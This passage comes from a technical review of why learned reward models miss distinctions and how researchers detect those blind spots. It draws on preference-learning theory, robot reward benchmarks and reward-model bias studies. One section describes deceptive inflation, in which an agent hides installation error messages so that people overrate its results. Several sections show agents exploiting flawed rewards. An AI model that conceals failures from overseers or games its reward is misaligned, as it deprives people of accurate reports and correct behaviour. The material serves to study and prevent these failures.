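If the embeddings are close but not equal, the model may rank the answers correctly and still undervalue the difference. If they are 0.1 apart along one axis, and that axis has a weight of 5, the score gap is 0.5 and the model predicts that people will choose the correct answer 62% of the time. An agent trained on these scores would accept a wrong dose for any other improvement worth more than 0.5 points, although people's choices imply that the correct dose is worth 2.94 points.

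### Why the reward cannot reveal the error

The limit on detectors and the difference between lost and unused distinctions also apply to reward models. Unlike an agent's blind spots, though, a reward model's can't show up in the reward during training, because the model defines that reward. The Catcher agent loses 100 points when it sits under a bad fruit, so a developer can see from the scores that something is wrong. But if a reward model scores right and wrong doses alike, an agent that gives wrong doses gets as much reward as one that doesn't, and its training curve looks just as good. To detect the problem, a developer needs evidence from outside the training loop, such as new human comparisons or a check of the agent's answers against the facts.

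Training can also make the error more common. The agent has no incentive to preserve a feature that the reward model doesn't score, so the feature may drift. If it competes with a feature that the model does score, training pushes it to an extreme. Suppose an agent divides one unit of effort between thoroughness t and accuracy a, and people value the answer at √t + √a. An even split is best, with a value of 1.41. A reward model that scores only √t leads the agent to put all its effort into thoroughness, which raises the model's score from 0.71 to 1 but lowers the answer's value to people from 1.41 to 1. Wrong doses may therefore be rare in the reward model's training data and common in the finished agent's answers.

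### Three sources of equal scores

A reward model can give the same score to two outcomes that deserve different scores. This can happen because the model merges their representations, because the training comparisons never vary the feature that distinguishes them, or because the people comparing the outcomes cannot see that feature.

When the model merges the outcomes, people's choices reflect a distinction that the model cannot reproduce. The encoder may have dropped that distinction, or the model's input may never have included it.

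When the comparisons never vary the feature, the embedding may record it perfectly. Consider a linear head with weights w on a frozen encoder φ. If a share p of people prefer x to y and the model predicts P, the gradient of the loss for this pair is

(P − p) × (φ(x) − φ(y)).

Each update therefore moves w only along differences that occur in the training pairs. If both answers in every pair give the right dose, and nothing else in the pairs varies along the same direction, the weight on the dose keeps its starting value, so the final score for a wrong dose depends on how the developer initialized the head.

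When people cannot see the feature, the model may reproduce their choices exactly and still give the wrong scores. The table shows how the three cases differ for the two answers about medicine.

| Source | People's choices on the pair | Model's loss | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model merges the outcomes | 95 to 5 | 0.693, when 0.199 is attainable | A better encoder or fuller input |
| Comparisons never vary the feature | None in the training data | Unknown until someone collects them | Comparisons that vary it |
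| People cannot see the feature | 50 to 50 | 0.693, the lowest attainable | More information for the people who compare |

The same loss of 0.693 appears in two rows, so a developer has to compare it with the lowest loss that people's choices allow. Even a perfect fit doesn't rule out a blind spot, because the people who supplied the comparisons may not have known the facts that the definition requires overseers to know.

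### Feedback from people who cannot see everything

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the case where the agent has the full state but people see only part of it. Let G(s) be the true return of a sequence of states s, and let O(s) be what a person sees of it. The person then assigns a probability B(s′ | O(s)) to each sequence s′ that might have happened, and compares outcomes by their expected return. With unlimited data, standard training recovers, up to a constant,

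G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over s′.

Two sequences that look the same to the person therefore get the same learned return, however different they are.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the person who reads the log. When the log doesn't mention the second package, the person can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried to install it. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −5, a visible failure −3 and a skipped installation 0. A person who gives hidden failure a probability of 20% values that log at −1. The learned reward then puts a hidden failure 2 points above a visible one, although it is 2 points worse. The learned reward favors hiding the error whenever the person gives hidden failure a probability below 60%.

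Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent gains by making people overestimate its results. An agent may also accept a lower true return to stop people from underestimating its results, which they call overjustification. In their example, a successful installation leaves no message, so a suspicious person may assume that the agent skipped it. The agent therefore produces a long log that the person would rather not read. They prove that if the state fully determines what people see, a policy that is optimal for the learned return but not for the true return has at least one of these problems, compared with a truly optimal policy that is not optimal for the learned return.

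Giving the learning algorithm information about what people can see helps only in some cases. In four small tests with simulated humans, standard training always failed to find the best policy, while an algorithm given the humans' exact beliefs found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback contained too little information to determine the right answer. In the installation example, a success produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. People's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success, and no algorithm can recover two values from their average. A better encoder wouldn't help either. People would need to see more of what the agent did, or have a reliable way to ask about it.

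### Disagreement as a sign of hidden context

People's choices sometimes depend on information that is not part of the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this information hidden context. A common example is the identity of the person choosing, because developers usually pool comparisons from many people.

They illustrate the problem with a college-admissions chatbot that can tell students about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and value the information at 10, while the other 80% find it a slight nuisance and value it at −1. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it is better on average. But 80% of the comparisons favour other content, so the reward model learns to score the information lower. The loss doesn't reveal the error,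 because predicting that 20% of comparisons will favour the information is the best a model can do without data on the user's income.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of training ranks outcomes by their Borda count, the average probability that an outcome beats the others. They assume unlimited comparisons between random pairs and a model that can assign any scores. Setting the gradient to zero shows why. At the minimum of the loss, the model's predicted wins for each outcome a must match its actual wins:

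Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summed over the other outcomes c,

where p(a, c) is the share of people who prefer a to c. (Regularization adds a term but doesn't change the ranking.) The left side rises with r(a), so outcomes with more wins get higher scores.

The Borda count can reject an option that beats every other one. Suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by three votes to two, so it wins an average of 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 70%, so the model scores B highest. If C were not in the data, A would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes widely used RLHF objectives as inheriting this failure. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's caution that the comparison with voting is imperfect, because an election has a fixed list of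 candidates, while a language model has a vast range of possible outputs that changes as it trains.

No algorithm can always recover the average value from comparisons, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove, because a choice doesn't show how much the person cares. A low-income student who values the grant information at 10 makes the same choice as one who values it at 1. What an algorithm can do is estimate where people disagree. Their method gives each outcome a mean score μ and a spread s instead of a single score, and predicts

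P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A summary measure, r², is the variance of the means divided by that variance plus the average s². A low value suggests that something outside the input affects people's choices.

They tested this on a public data set from Anthropic. People had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model had no label showing which. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. A second version of the method, which fits probabilities for a fixed set of scores, also gave its lowest r² for the mixture. But its r² for the harmlessness data was 0.53, the same as the first version's for the mixture, so a single r² value is hard to interpret without others from the same version.

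The spread can also be used to make a reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The second version did so 32.1% of the time using its mean score, but only 13.4% using the bottom 1% of each answer's estimated range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

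The same approach should reveal some mergers inside the encoder. If the encoder merges an excellent answer with a terrible one, the merged answer will sometimes beat and sometimes lose to the same rivals, and the fitted spread will be wide. This resembles the contradictory labels that revealed aliasing in Catcher, except that here the network pools the cases. A wide spread may also come from careless choices or real differences in taste, so someone still has to read the answers to find the cause. A feature that people cannot see, or that the comparisons never vary, will not produce any disagreement to detect.

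### Corrections that no weighting explains

A robot can also use people's corrections to look for a missing feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that learns what people want from demonstrations and pushes. The robot assumes that people want to minimize a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance between a cup and the table. If a person cares about something else, such as keeping the cup upright, a standard learner adjusts the weights of its known features and learns something false about what the person wants.

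Their robot therefore estimates a confidence β along with the weights. Under its model, the probability of a human input falls exponentially with β times its cost, so the input looks random when β is zero. If β is low for every choice of weights, the features probably cannot explain what the person wants. The weights must have a fixed length, because doubling them and halving β would give the same predictions.

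For a push u, the estimate is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where u\* is the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on human effort. Take a seven-jointed arm with λ = 1 and a push with ‖u‖² = 10. If the person pushes almost straight towards the table, ‖u\*‖² might be 9, which gives β = 3.5. If the person mostly twists the cup and moves it only slightly closer to the table, ‖u\*‖² might be 1, and β falls to 0.39.

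In one example, a person pushed a robot's arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot's only feature was distance to the table. A standard learner changed the weight on that distance and moved erratically, while the robot that estimated β learned much less from the pushes and moved smoothly. The method indicates that a feature is missing but doesn't identify it, and the robot still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright.

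Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer set of features makes the problem harder to detect, because some weighting will explain almost any single input, and the remaining error looks like human noise. This is a serious limitation for learned reward models, since a linear head on an embedding with 4,096 coordinates can perfectly fit whatever people chose in 200 comparisons, as long as the 200 differences between embeddings are linearly independent. Unless two embeddings are identical, a missing feature may then go unnoticed until the comparisons far outnumber the coordinates. Limiting the size of the weights or testing on new comparisons would make the check more informative.

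### Aligning representations before learning rewards

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, argue that developers should deal with missing features before they fit a reward. A person judges a robot by an internal representation of what matters in the task, but the robot interprets the person's feedback through its own representation. If the two differ, the robot may learn the wrong reward even from accurate feedback. They propose to choose the robot's representation φ_R so that it maximizes

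−min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · dim(φ_R),

where φ_H is the person's representation, F is a linear map, and the sum covers the situations the robot may meet. The first term measures how well a linear probe could recover everything the person considers relevant. The second penalizes size, to discourage the robot from relying on irrelevant details.

Nobody can observe φ_H directly, and Bobu and colleagues offer no practical way to solve the whole problem. They recommend asking people about the representation itself, for example by having them label features or judge which behaviours are similar. They review three studies that measured alignment in some form. In one, features that people taught one at a time had about a third of the error of raw observations, but the advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. In another, embeddings trained without human guidance were sometimes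 much worse than raw observations.

The survey accepts that a large enough network could, in theory, make this step unnecessary. Raw observations contain everything the robot's sensors record, so the network could find the relevant features while it learns the reward. But the survey argues that this would take an impractically large and varied set of human judgements. Without them, the network would rely on details that merely happened to accompany good behaviour in training.

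Each side is right about a different source of error. A large network is less likely to merge two outcomes, and the vision-language models that encoded evidence without using it suggest that large pretrained encoders often keep more information than the later layers use. But a larger network still cannot learn the value of a feature that never varies in the comparisons. Pretraining weakens that objection, because a reward model built on a language model doesn't have to learn every feature from human judgements. The developer may then need only a modest number of comparisons that vary the right feature, but someone has to identify that feature first.

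Neither approach helps when people cannot see the feature. If their representation φ_H omits it, the penalty on size would favour removing it from the robot's representation too. Bobu and colleagues recognize that a robot may have useful information that people lack, and suggest that it show people examples of what it has detected. For a hidden error message, the robot would have to do this before anyone compared the outcomes.

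### Side-effect penalties that depend on an encoder

The same problem can affect a reward that no human judgements helped to define. A side-effect penalty discourages an agent from making unnecessary changes to its surroundings, so that designers don't have to list everything it should leave alone. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, subtract from the task reward a penalty proportional to

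|Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and Q is the action value for an auxiliary reward unrelated to the task. An action is expensive if it changes how much auxiliary reward the agent could collect later. In their main experiments, the auxiliary reward was the output of an encoder that compressed each image to a single number. They trained the encoder on 100,000 frames of random exploration.

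The penalty was tested in SafeLife, a grid game where the agent can destroy fragile green patterns that the task reward ignores. Compared with an agent trained without the penalty, the penalized agent caused 28% as many side effects in one building task, 63% as many in a version with more green cells, and 39% as many in a version with randomly spawning cells. In a task that involved removing cells, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects.

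An effect escapes this penalty if it changes neither the encoder's output nor the outputs the agent can reach later. The agent could then destroy something valuable with no effect on its reward. Compression to a single number makes such omissions likely, and the autoencoder in the Atari study did no better than an untrained network on small objects. The agent's task reward fell as Turner and colleagues added more levels, which led them to suspect that one number cannot properly encode a large variety of levels.

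An encoder with more dimensions usually led to more side effects, apparently because the auxiliary values became harder to learn. The penalty also worked when the encoder output only one number, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the encoder recording green cells specifically. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns reduces what the agent can achieve under many different rewards, so almost any auxiliary reward would reflect some of the damage. However, their side-effect score counted only changes to green cells, so it doesn't show which other changes the penalty missed. A tester could find those by making one change at a time to a level, such as removing a single pattern, and checking whether the auxiliary values change.

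## Experiments on what reward models fail to distinguish

Researchers can most easily study what a reward model misses when a program supplies the true reward. They can generate comparisons from that reward, train a reward model on them and watch how an agent behaves when it maximizes the learned scores. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) did this with simulated robots to look for causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that accompanied good behaviour in training but didn't make it good.

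### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

For each task, Tien and colleagues took a skilled policy and replaced some, all or none of its actions with random ones. They recorded 324 attempts and used the true reward to compare every pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. A small network learned to score the attempts, and a new agent then trained on those scores.

| Task | Test comparisons ranked correctly | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
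|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a patient's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the worse agent a higher score than it gave the agent trained on the true reward. The scores therefore rewarded the worse agent's behavior, and more training on them wouldn't have helped.

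In the feeding task, let d be the spoon's distance in front of the patient's mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward includes a penalty on |d|, but the reward model learned something closer to a penalty on d. The two agree while the spoon is in front of the face, where it stayed in most recordings. At d = −10, the true penalty is 10 but the learned one is −10, which is a bonus, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The network received d and responded to its sign, so it distinguished the two sides of the head, but it ranked them wrongly because the comparisons hardly ever included the far side.

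Tien and colleagues also removed a distinction directly by hiding the food from the reward model. An agent trained on that model's scores brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could observe the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it could not observe the food, so an agent may not need to observe something that its reward model has to observe.

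To compare learned and true rewards without training an agent, the study used a distance called EPIC, which ignores differences in scale and certain other changes that leave the best policy the same. Once it has removed those differences, EPIC depends only on the correlation ρ between the two rewards:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.707 for uncorrelated ones. The table lists the distance to the true reward, with the corresponding correlation in brackets.

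| Reward model | On states like those in its training data | On states reached in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
| Larger network | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |
| Food observed | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.309 (0.81) |
| Food hidden | 0.684 (0.06) | 0.699 (0.02) |

The larger network matched the true reward better on familiar states but worse on the states that the agent went on to reach. More capacity alone therefore does not always fix a learned reward. However, this is a single comparison of two networks, and larger reward models did produce better agents in the feeding task with the most data.

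In the last row, where the food was hidden, the learned reward was already almost uncorrelated with the true one on familiar states. The missing input was therefore detectable before any agent trained on the reward, whereas the errors of the networks in the first two rows appeared mainly afterwards. In practice, a developer has no true reward to check against and would have to look for the missing input in the loss on well-chosen comparisons.

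The itch-scratching task adds a case between these two. The reward model received everything it needed to work out whether the robot had scratched, including the tool's position, its force and their previous values. It still didn't learn to reward scratching, even with a larger network and more data. When Tien and colleagues added one entry that recorded whether a scratch had occurred, performance improved drastically. The original input contained this information in a form that the network couldn't learn to use from comparisons.

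Collecting more comparisons as the agent learned didn't solve the problem either. Over 50 rounds, the researchers added comparisons involving the newest agent's behaviour and continued training both networks. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the agent still performed badly.

The reward models were small networks that read hand-written features, and a program made the comparisons. In a simulated running task whose true reward depended almost entirely on speed, the learned reward was roughly right once the model had enough data. The experiments show that the failure can occur even when accuracy is high, but they don't measure how common it is in today's reward models.

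Later studies tried to make reward models less dependent on accidental cues. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) built a test in which a language reward model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. The other four always came from the same category. When that category was fruit throughout training, "not a fruit" was a perfect rule. A model trained only on these comparisons often did no better than chance (20%) on other categories. The "not a fruit" rule gives equal scores to four vegetables and a dessert, so a model that relies on it can't pick out the dessert. A model trained with the paper's method, which also uses unlabelled examples from the new category, learned the intended rule.

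*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) instead asks people for a short written reason with each choice, which can show which of two correlated features mattered. It reports much less causal confusion. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the embedding into factors that should determine the score and factors that shouldn't, such as the length of an answer. Both approaches address cues that the model wrongly uses, but they can't restore a feature that the input leaves out.

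### Saliency maps of learned rewards

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency maps to reward models, which they believed was a first. They trained their reward models directly on the true reward, which is easier than learning from human choices.

Michaud and colleagues examined a reward model for a small grid in which an agent moves towards a goal block. The model took the images before and after each step as input, and the true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block. They calculated the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. The output depended almost entirely on the second image. They guessed that the model had learned to output 1 whenever no goal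 block was visible, since the agent hides the block by standing on it.

They tested the guess with handmade images. When they deleted the block, the score was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. The network had failed to distinguish "the agent is on the goal" from "there is no goal". When they showed two blocks and put the agent on one, the score was close to 0.

Surprisingly, an agent trained on this reward in the grid with two blocks did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The score was about 0 when the agent reached a block and slightly negative otherwise, so the right behaviour still earned the most reward. An error in the scores matters only if it changes which behaviour is best, and a saliency map cannot show whether the best behaviour has changed.

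The maps also showed that a reward model for the game Seaquest had learned to rely on the score display. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, the reward model relied on the ball. The maps are useful for finding what a reward depends on. To find what it ignores, someone has to notice that an important part of the picture is dark on the map, and a dark region is only weak evidence that the model ignores it. For example, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, even though its output depends heavily on its input.

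### CLIP as a reward

Image encoders trained on captions let researchers write a reward as a sentence. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP to score pictures of a simulated humanoid. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the picture and the embedding of a text such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

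The humanoid learned to kneel, stand up, raise its arms, sit in the lotus position and do the splits, all with a 100% success rate. It put its hands on its hips in only 64% of attempts and never learned to cross its arms. Both poses look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP cannot detect such subtle differences.

The conjecture is plausible, but equal rewards don't establish it. The reward depends only on the angle between the image embedding z and the text embedding g. Two pictures can each have a cosine of 0.3 with the text while their embeddings, scaled to length 1, are up to 1.91 apart, which is further than two perpendicular vectors. The image embeddings may therefore encode the position of the arms in a direction that the reward doesn't measure. A probe on the image embeddings would test whether they do.

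An optional step in the method removes distinctions on purpose. Besides the task, the user describes the ordinary scene, for example as "a humanoid robot", and the method pulls each picture's embedding towards the line between the embeddings of the two descriptions. At full strength, any two pictures with the same position along that line get the same reward. This removes irrelevant details such as the background, but it would also remove a relevant detail that the descriptions didn't capture, so Rocamonde and colleagues left the strength adjustable.

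Larger CLIP models matched human labels more closely, and the agent learned to kneel only with the largest of the four models tested. More realistic colours raised the success rate for kneeling from 36% to 91% with the original camera. The pose was the same in both cases, so the encoder's ability to distinguish it depended on the rest of the picture.

### Near-successes in robot videos

Developers now often ask a full vision-language model (VLM) whether a robot has succeeded. *RoboReward* (2026) reports mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. It gave the top grade of 5 to a robot that was holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of putting it down on the towel. It also gave a 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed, and a 2 to one that opened the drawer.

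*Robometer* (2026), which introduces a reward model trained on comparisons of robot attempts, found that GPT-5-mini classified most failed and partly successful attempts as successes.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured such errors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. Performance depended mainly on the visual evidence needed to judge an attempt. The models did very well when success meant an object had visibly moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning didn't correct this.

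Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by a little over 2 points without any training. The full frame therefore contained some evidence that the model had failed to use. But the gain was small, and a camera may not show whether a peg has gone all the way in.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest equivalent to a matched-input test. Its benchmark contrasts attempts that share a cue for success but differ in whether they deserve credit. It has 1,117 videos of real robots and covers 27 systems, including VLMs from 2026.

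| Shared cue | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motion, such as wiping | Whether the stain is gone | Systems vary widely in how much credit they give failures |
| A completed grasp and release | Whether the object and destination are right | Hardest case for judging progress moment by moment |
| A condition the robot achieved | Whether the condition still holds | Most systems respond better than to other setbacks |
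| The attempt itself | Whether the camera shows the outcome | Nearly all get worse, and none can report that evidence is missing |

Wrong placements, where a robot put an object in the wrong location, were especially hard to detect. General-purpose VLMs often detected when a robot dropped an object, but they lowered their progress estimates after a wrong placement barely more often than at any other moment. Unlike a drop, which looks like a setback in any task, a wrong placement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. Specialized reward models did better but still missed at least half of the wrong placements.

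Changing the question also changed what a model detected. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, detected 36% of the setbacks when it compared two moments at a time, and 33% of the setbacks it reported were real. When it received the whole video in order, it detected 24%, and 74% of those it reported were real. The model receives different amounts of video under the two methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate how it uses its embeddings. But a setback that a model misses under one question may be detectable under another.

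When a camera misses evidence, the failure is at the sensor, and other cameras can supply what is missing. Liang and colleagues tested five models that accept several camera views as separate inputs. A poor main view plus two other views gave better results than a good main view alone. The benchmark measures only outputs, so for the other contrasts it doesn't show whether a model's encoder lost the difference or its later layers didn't use it.

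A reward model that only tracked elapsed time would perfectly pass a popular check, which is whether scores rise over the course of a successful video. On the benchmark's attempts that stalled or went backwards, the scores of nearly two thirds of the systems usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. The best systems could still often pick the most complete of several attempts, so a reward model can be good enough to filter recordings but a poor guide for training.

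*CriticHack* (2026) trained a robot policy on scores from the reward model Robometer. Successes became more common, but so did wrong-object failures, such as opening the drawer next to the right one. Training on the simulator's own signal made only successes more common. Robometer ranked wrong-object failures no higher than successes, so it passed the usual check of separating the two.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Training that limits how far a policy moves from its starting point multiplies each outcome's frequency by roughly exp(r), where r is the outcome's score in suitable units. If success scores 2, a wrong object 1.5 and every other failure 0, the frequencies change as follows.

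| Outcome | Before | Weight after training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 | 50% |
| Wrong object | 20% | 0.2 × 4.48 = 0.90 | 30% |
| Other failure | 60% | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | 20% |

The reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly, but the gap between success and a wrong object is too small compared with the gap between a wrong object and the lowest-ranked outcome.

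Two successful attempts can also differ in ways that the task description leaves out. *Position* (2026), which argues that robot reward models need more data on bad behaviour, gives the example of a robot that moves an object to the right place but knocks over a bowl on the way. It compares the reward models' rankings of real attempts with people's rankings. This is a better test than checking only for success, because people can rank an attempt lower for knocking over the bowl.

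### Small edits to text

One can test a language reward model by changing one property of an answer and leaving the rest alone. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses two kinds of edit to train a more robust model. The score should change when an edit makes the answer better or worse in a specific respect, and stay the same when an edit alters only properties such as length or formatting.

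The difference between the two is clearest in a simple model of the score, where a reward model adds c points for a correct answer and s points for a polished style. The table shows what each comparison measures.

| Comparison | Difference in score | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong answers in the same style | c | A missed distinction, if c is near zero |
| Plain and polished versions of the same answer | s | An unwanted distinction, if s is large |
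| A plain correct answer and a polished wrong one | c − s | One or the other |

Only the first comparison can show that a reward model fails to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If c is 0.5 and s is 1, the model ranks every correct answer above a wrong one when their styles match, but ranks every polished wrong answer above a plain correct one. On the mixed pairs alone, its rankings would be the same as those of a model with c = 0.

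*RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on subtle differences in content and on style. Even the best scored near chance when the incorrect response was more polished. A model that ignored correctness and always preferred polish would get nearly all such pairs wrong, so a score near 50% suggests that correctness had some influence but style often outweighed it.

Those results are from 2024, and newer reward models may handle these pairs better. But *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five strong reward models and found that they still had problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. It also found new biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards the order of answers. Most of these biases are distinctions the models should not make, though a model that rewards confident mistakes may also be failing to detect that they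 are mistakes.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of the biases with a linear change inside the model, using few labelled examples and with no loss of general quality, but other biases persisted. Such a change can weaken the effect of a direction in the embedding, such as one that tracks length, but it can't restore a distinction that the encoder has lost.

Language models make unintended changes when they edit text. A model asked to rewrite a cheerful answer in a neutral tone may also fix the grammar, and the score then reflects both changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. Suppose the original answer scores 2.0, the neutral rewrite scores 1.8, and rewriting that neutral version to be cheerful again gives 2.3. Comparing the original with the neutral version suggests that the cheerful tone is worth 0.2, but only the neutral version has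 the better grammar. Both rewrites have it, so comparing them gives a fairer estimate of 0.5, assuming that the second rewrite adds no further side effects. Without the correction, an accidental improvement could cancel the effect of the intended edit and make a reward model appear insensitive to a property that does affect its scores.

### Whether several reward models reveal a shared omission

A developer might train several reward models and look for answers on which they disagree. This needs no extra labels, but whether it works depends on why the models give equal scores. If the models are separate heads on one shared encoder, and that encoder merges two answers, every head gives them equal scores, just as it would if the answers were equally good. Adding more heads doesn't change this.

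Disagreement between heads can help when the training comparisons never vary a feature, such as the dose of a medicine. Training then leaves each head's weight on that feature unchanged, so heads with different random starting weights will score a wrong dose differently. The developer can tell from this spread that the data don't determine the score. Heads that all start at zero would not show the spread. If the people who made the comparisons couldn't see a feature, every model learns the same wrong values from them, so agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

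Comparing reward models with separate encoders can expose more omissions, because only one model needs to register a difference for them to disagree. This helps less when the models share weaknesses, as Tong and colleagues found for text encoders. In Liang and colleagues' tests, most systems did worse at judging broken constraints than a rule that always predicts progress, and nearly all did worse with a poor camera view. Fein and colleagues also found that new reward models had some of the same biases as older ones. None of these studies measured disagreement, but their results make it unlikely that a typical group of reward models would expose every important omission.

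### Sparse autoencoders

An embedding's coordinates have no names, but a sparse autoencoder can often split it into components that people can interpret. It approximates the embedding z as

z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M,

where each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of one component, or feature. There are many more features than coordinates, but only a few have a nonzero strength for any one input.

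*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a small number of features. *SparseRM* (2025) trains a small preference model on selected features of Google's Gemma 2. On a test of truthfulness, four of the preference model's ten most important features concern whether a statement is correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features in an existing reward model and tests their importance by using them to corrupt or clean the training data.

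In principle, these tools can find a distinction that a reward model represents but barely uses. Suppose a feature for wrong doses has a strength of 3 in one answer and 0 in the other, and the head gives it a weight of 0.01. The feature then changes the score by only 0.03, whereas people's choices in the earlier example implied a gap of 2.94. A developer could discover this by reading through the features with low weights.

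All three studies concentrate on features that matter to the preference or to safety, so none carries out this search. The search would also miss anything that the encoder loses. A missing feature does not show that z lacks the distinction, because the sum only approximates z and the distinction may be in the remainder. Once someone has named the distinction, a probe trained directly on z would be a better test.

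### The full procedure on a reward model

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method for agents collects an overseer's objections, locates them among the agent's observations and predicts where new objections will occur. No published study appears to have applied all three steps to a reward model, although several have done parts of this.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) searches for a reward model's failures automatically. It takes the 5% of training comparisons with the lowest loss, generates altered versions of the answers and keeps those that reverse the model's ranking. A new reward model then trains on the original data plus these failures. The method assumes that an altered answer should keep its original rank. No person checks this, so an overseer might agree with some of the reversed rankings that the method counts as failures. The paper notes that human labels could be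 added.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for why a reward model scores some answers higher than others, tests them by editing the answers, and uses them to correct biases. It starts from differences in scores, so it is suited to finding distinctions the model should not make, but a distinction the model misses produces no difference to explain.

Researchers have come closer to the full procedure with image classifiers. *HiBug2* (2025) describes earlier methods that cluster a classifier's mistakes in an embedding and have people or a captioning model describe each cluster. Its own method also predicts errors beyond the data used to find them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares the groups it finds with known groups of errors, a check that a blind-spot method needs.

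Clustering is more complicated for reward models because each mistake concerns a pair of outcomes, not a single input. Clustering the differences between embeddings, φ(x) − φ(y), would put all mistakes caused by merged outcomes in one cluster near the origin, because the difference is close to zero whether the outcomes differ in a dose, a date or the colour of a drawer. Clustering the average of the two embeddings avoids this, and might show that the mistakes concern answers about medicines. Someone would still have to read the answers to find out what the reward model misses. A predictor trained on these clusters could flag a new pair for human review, although it couldn't tell which of two merged answers was better.

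The labels would also need cleaning. If a reward model ranks 95% of pairs correctly and people make a random mistake on 5%, the two disagree on 9.5% of pairs, and the person is wrong in half of those. A developer would therefore need several independent judgements of each disputed pair before treating the disagreement as evidence of a blind spot.
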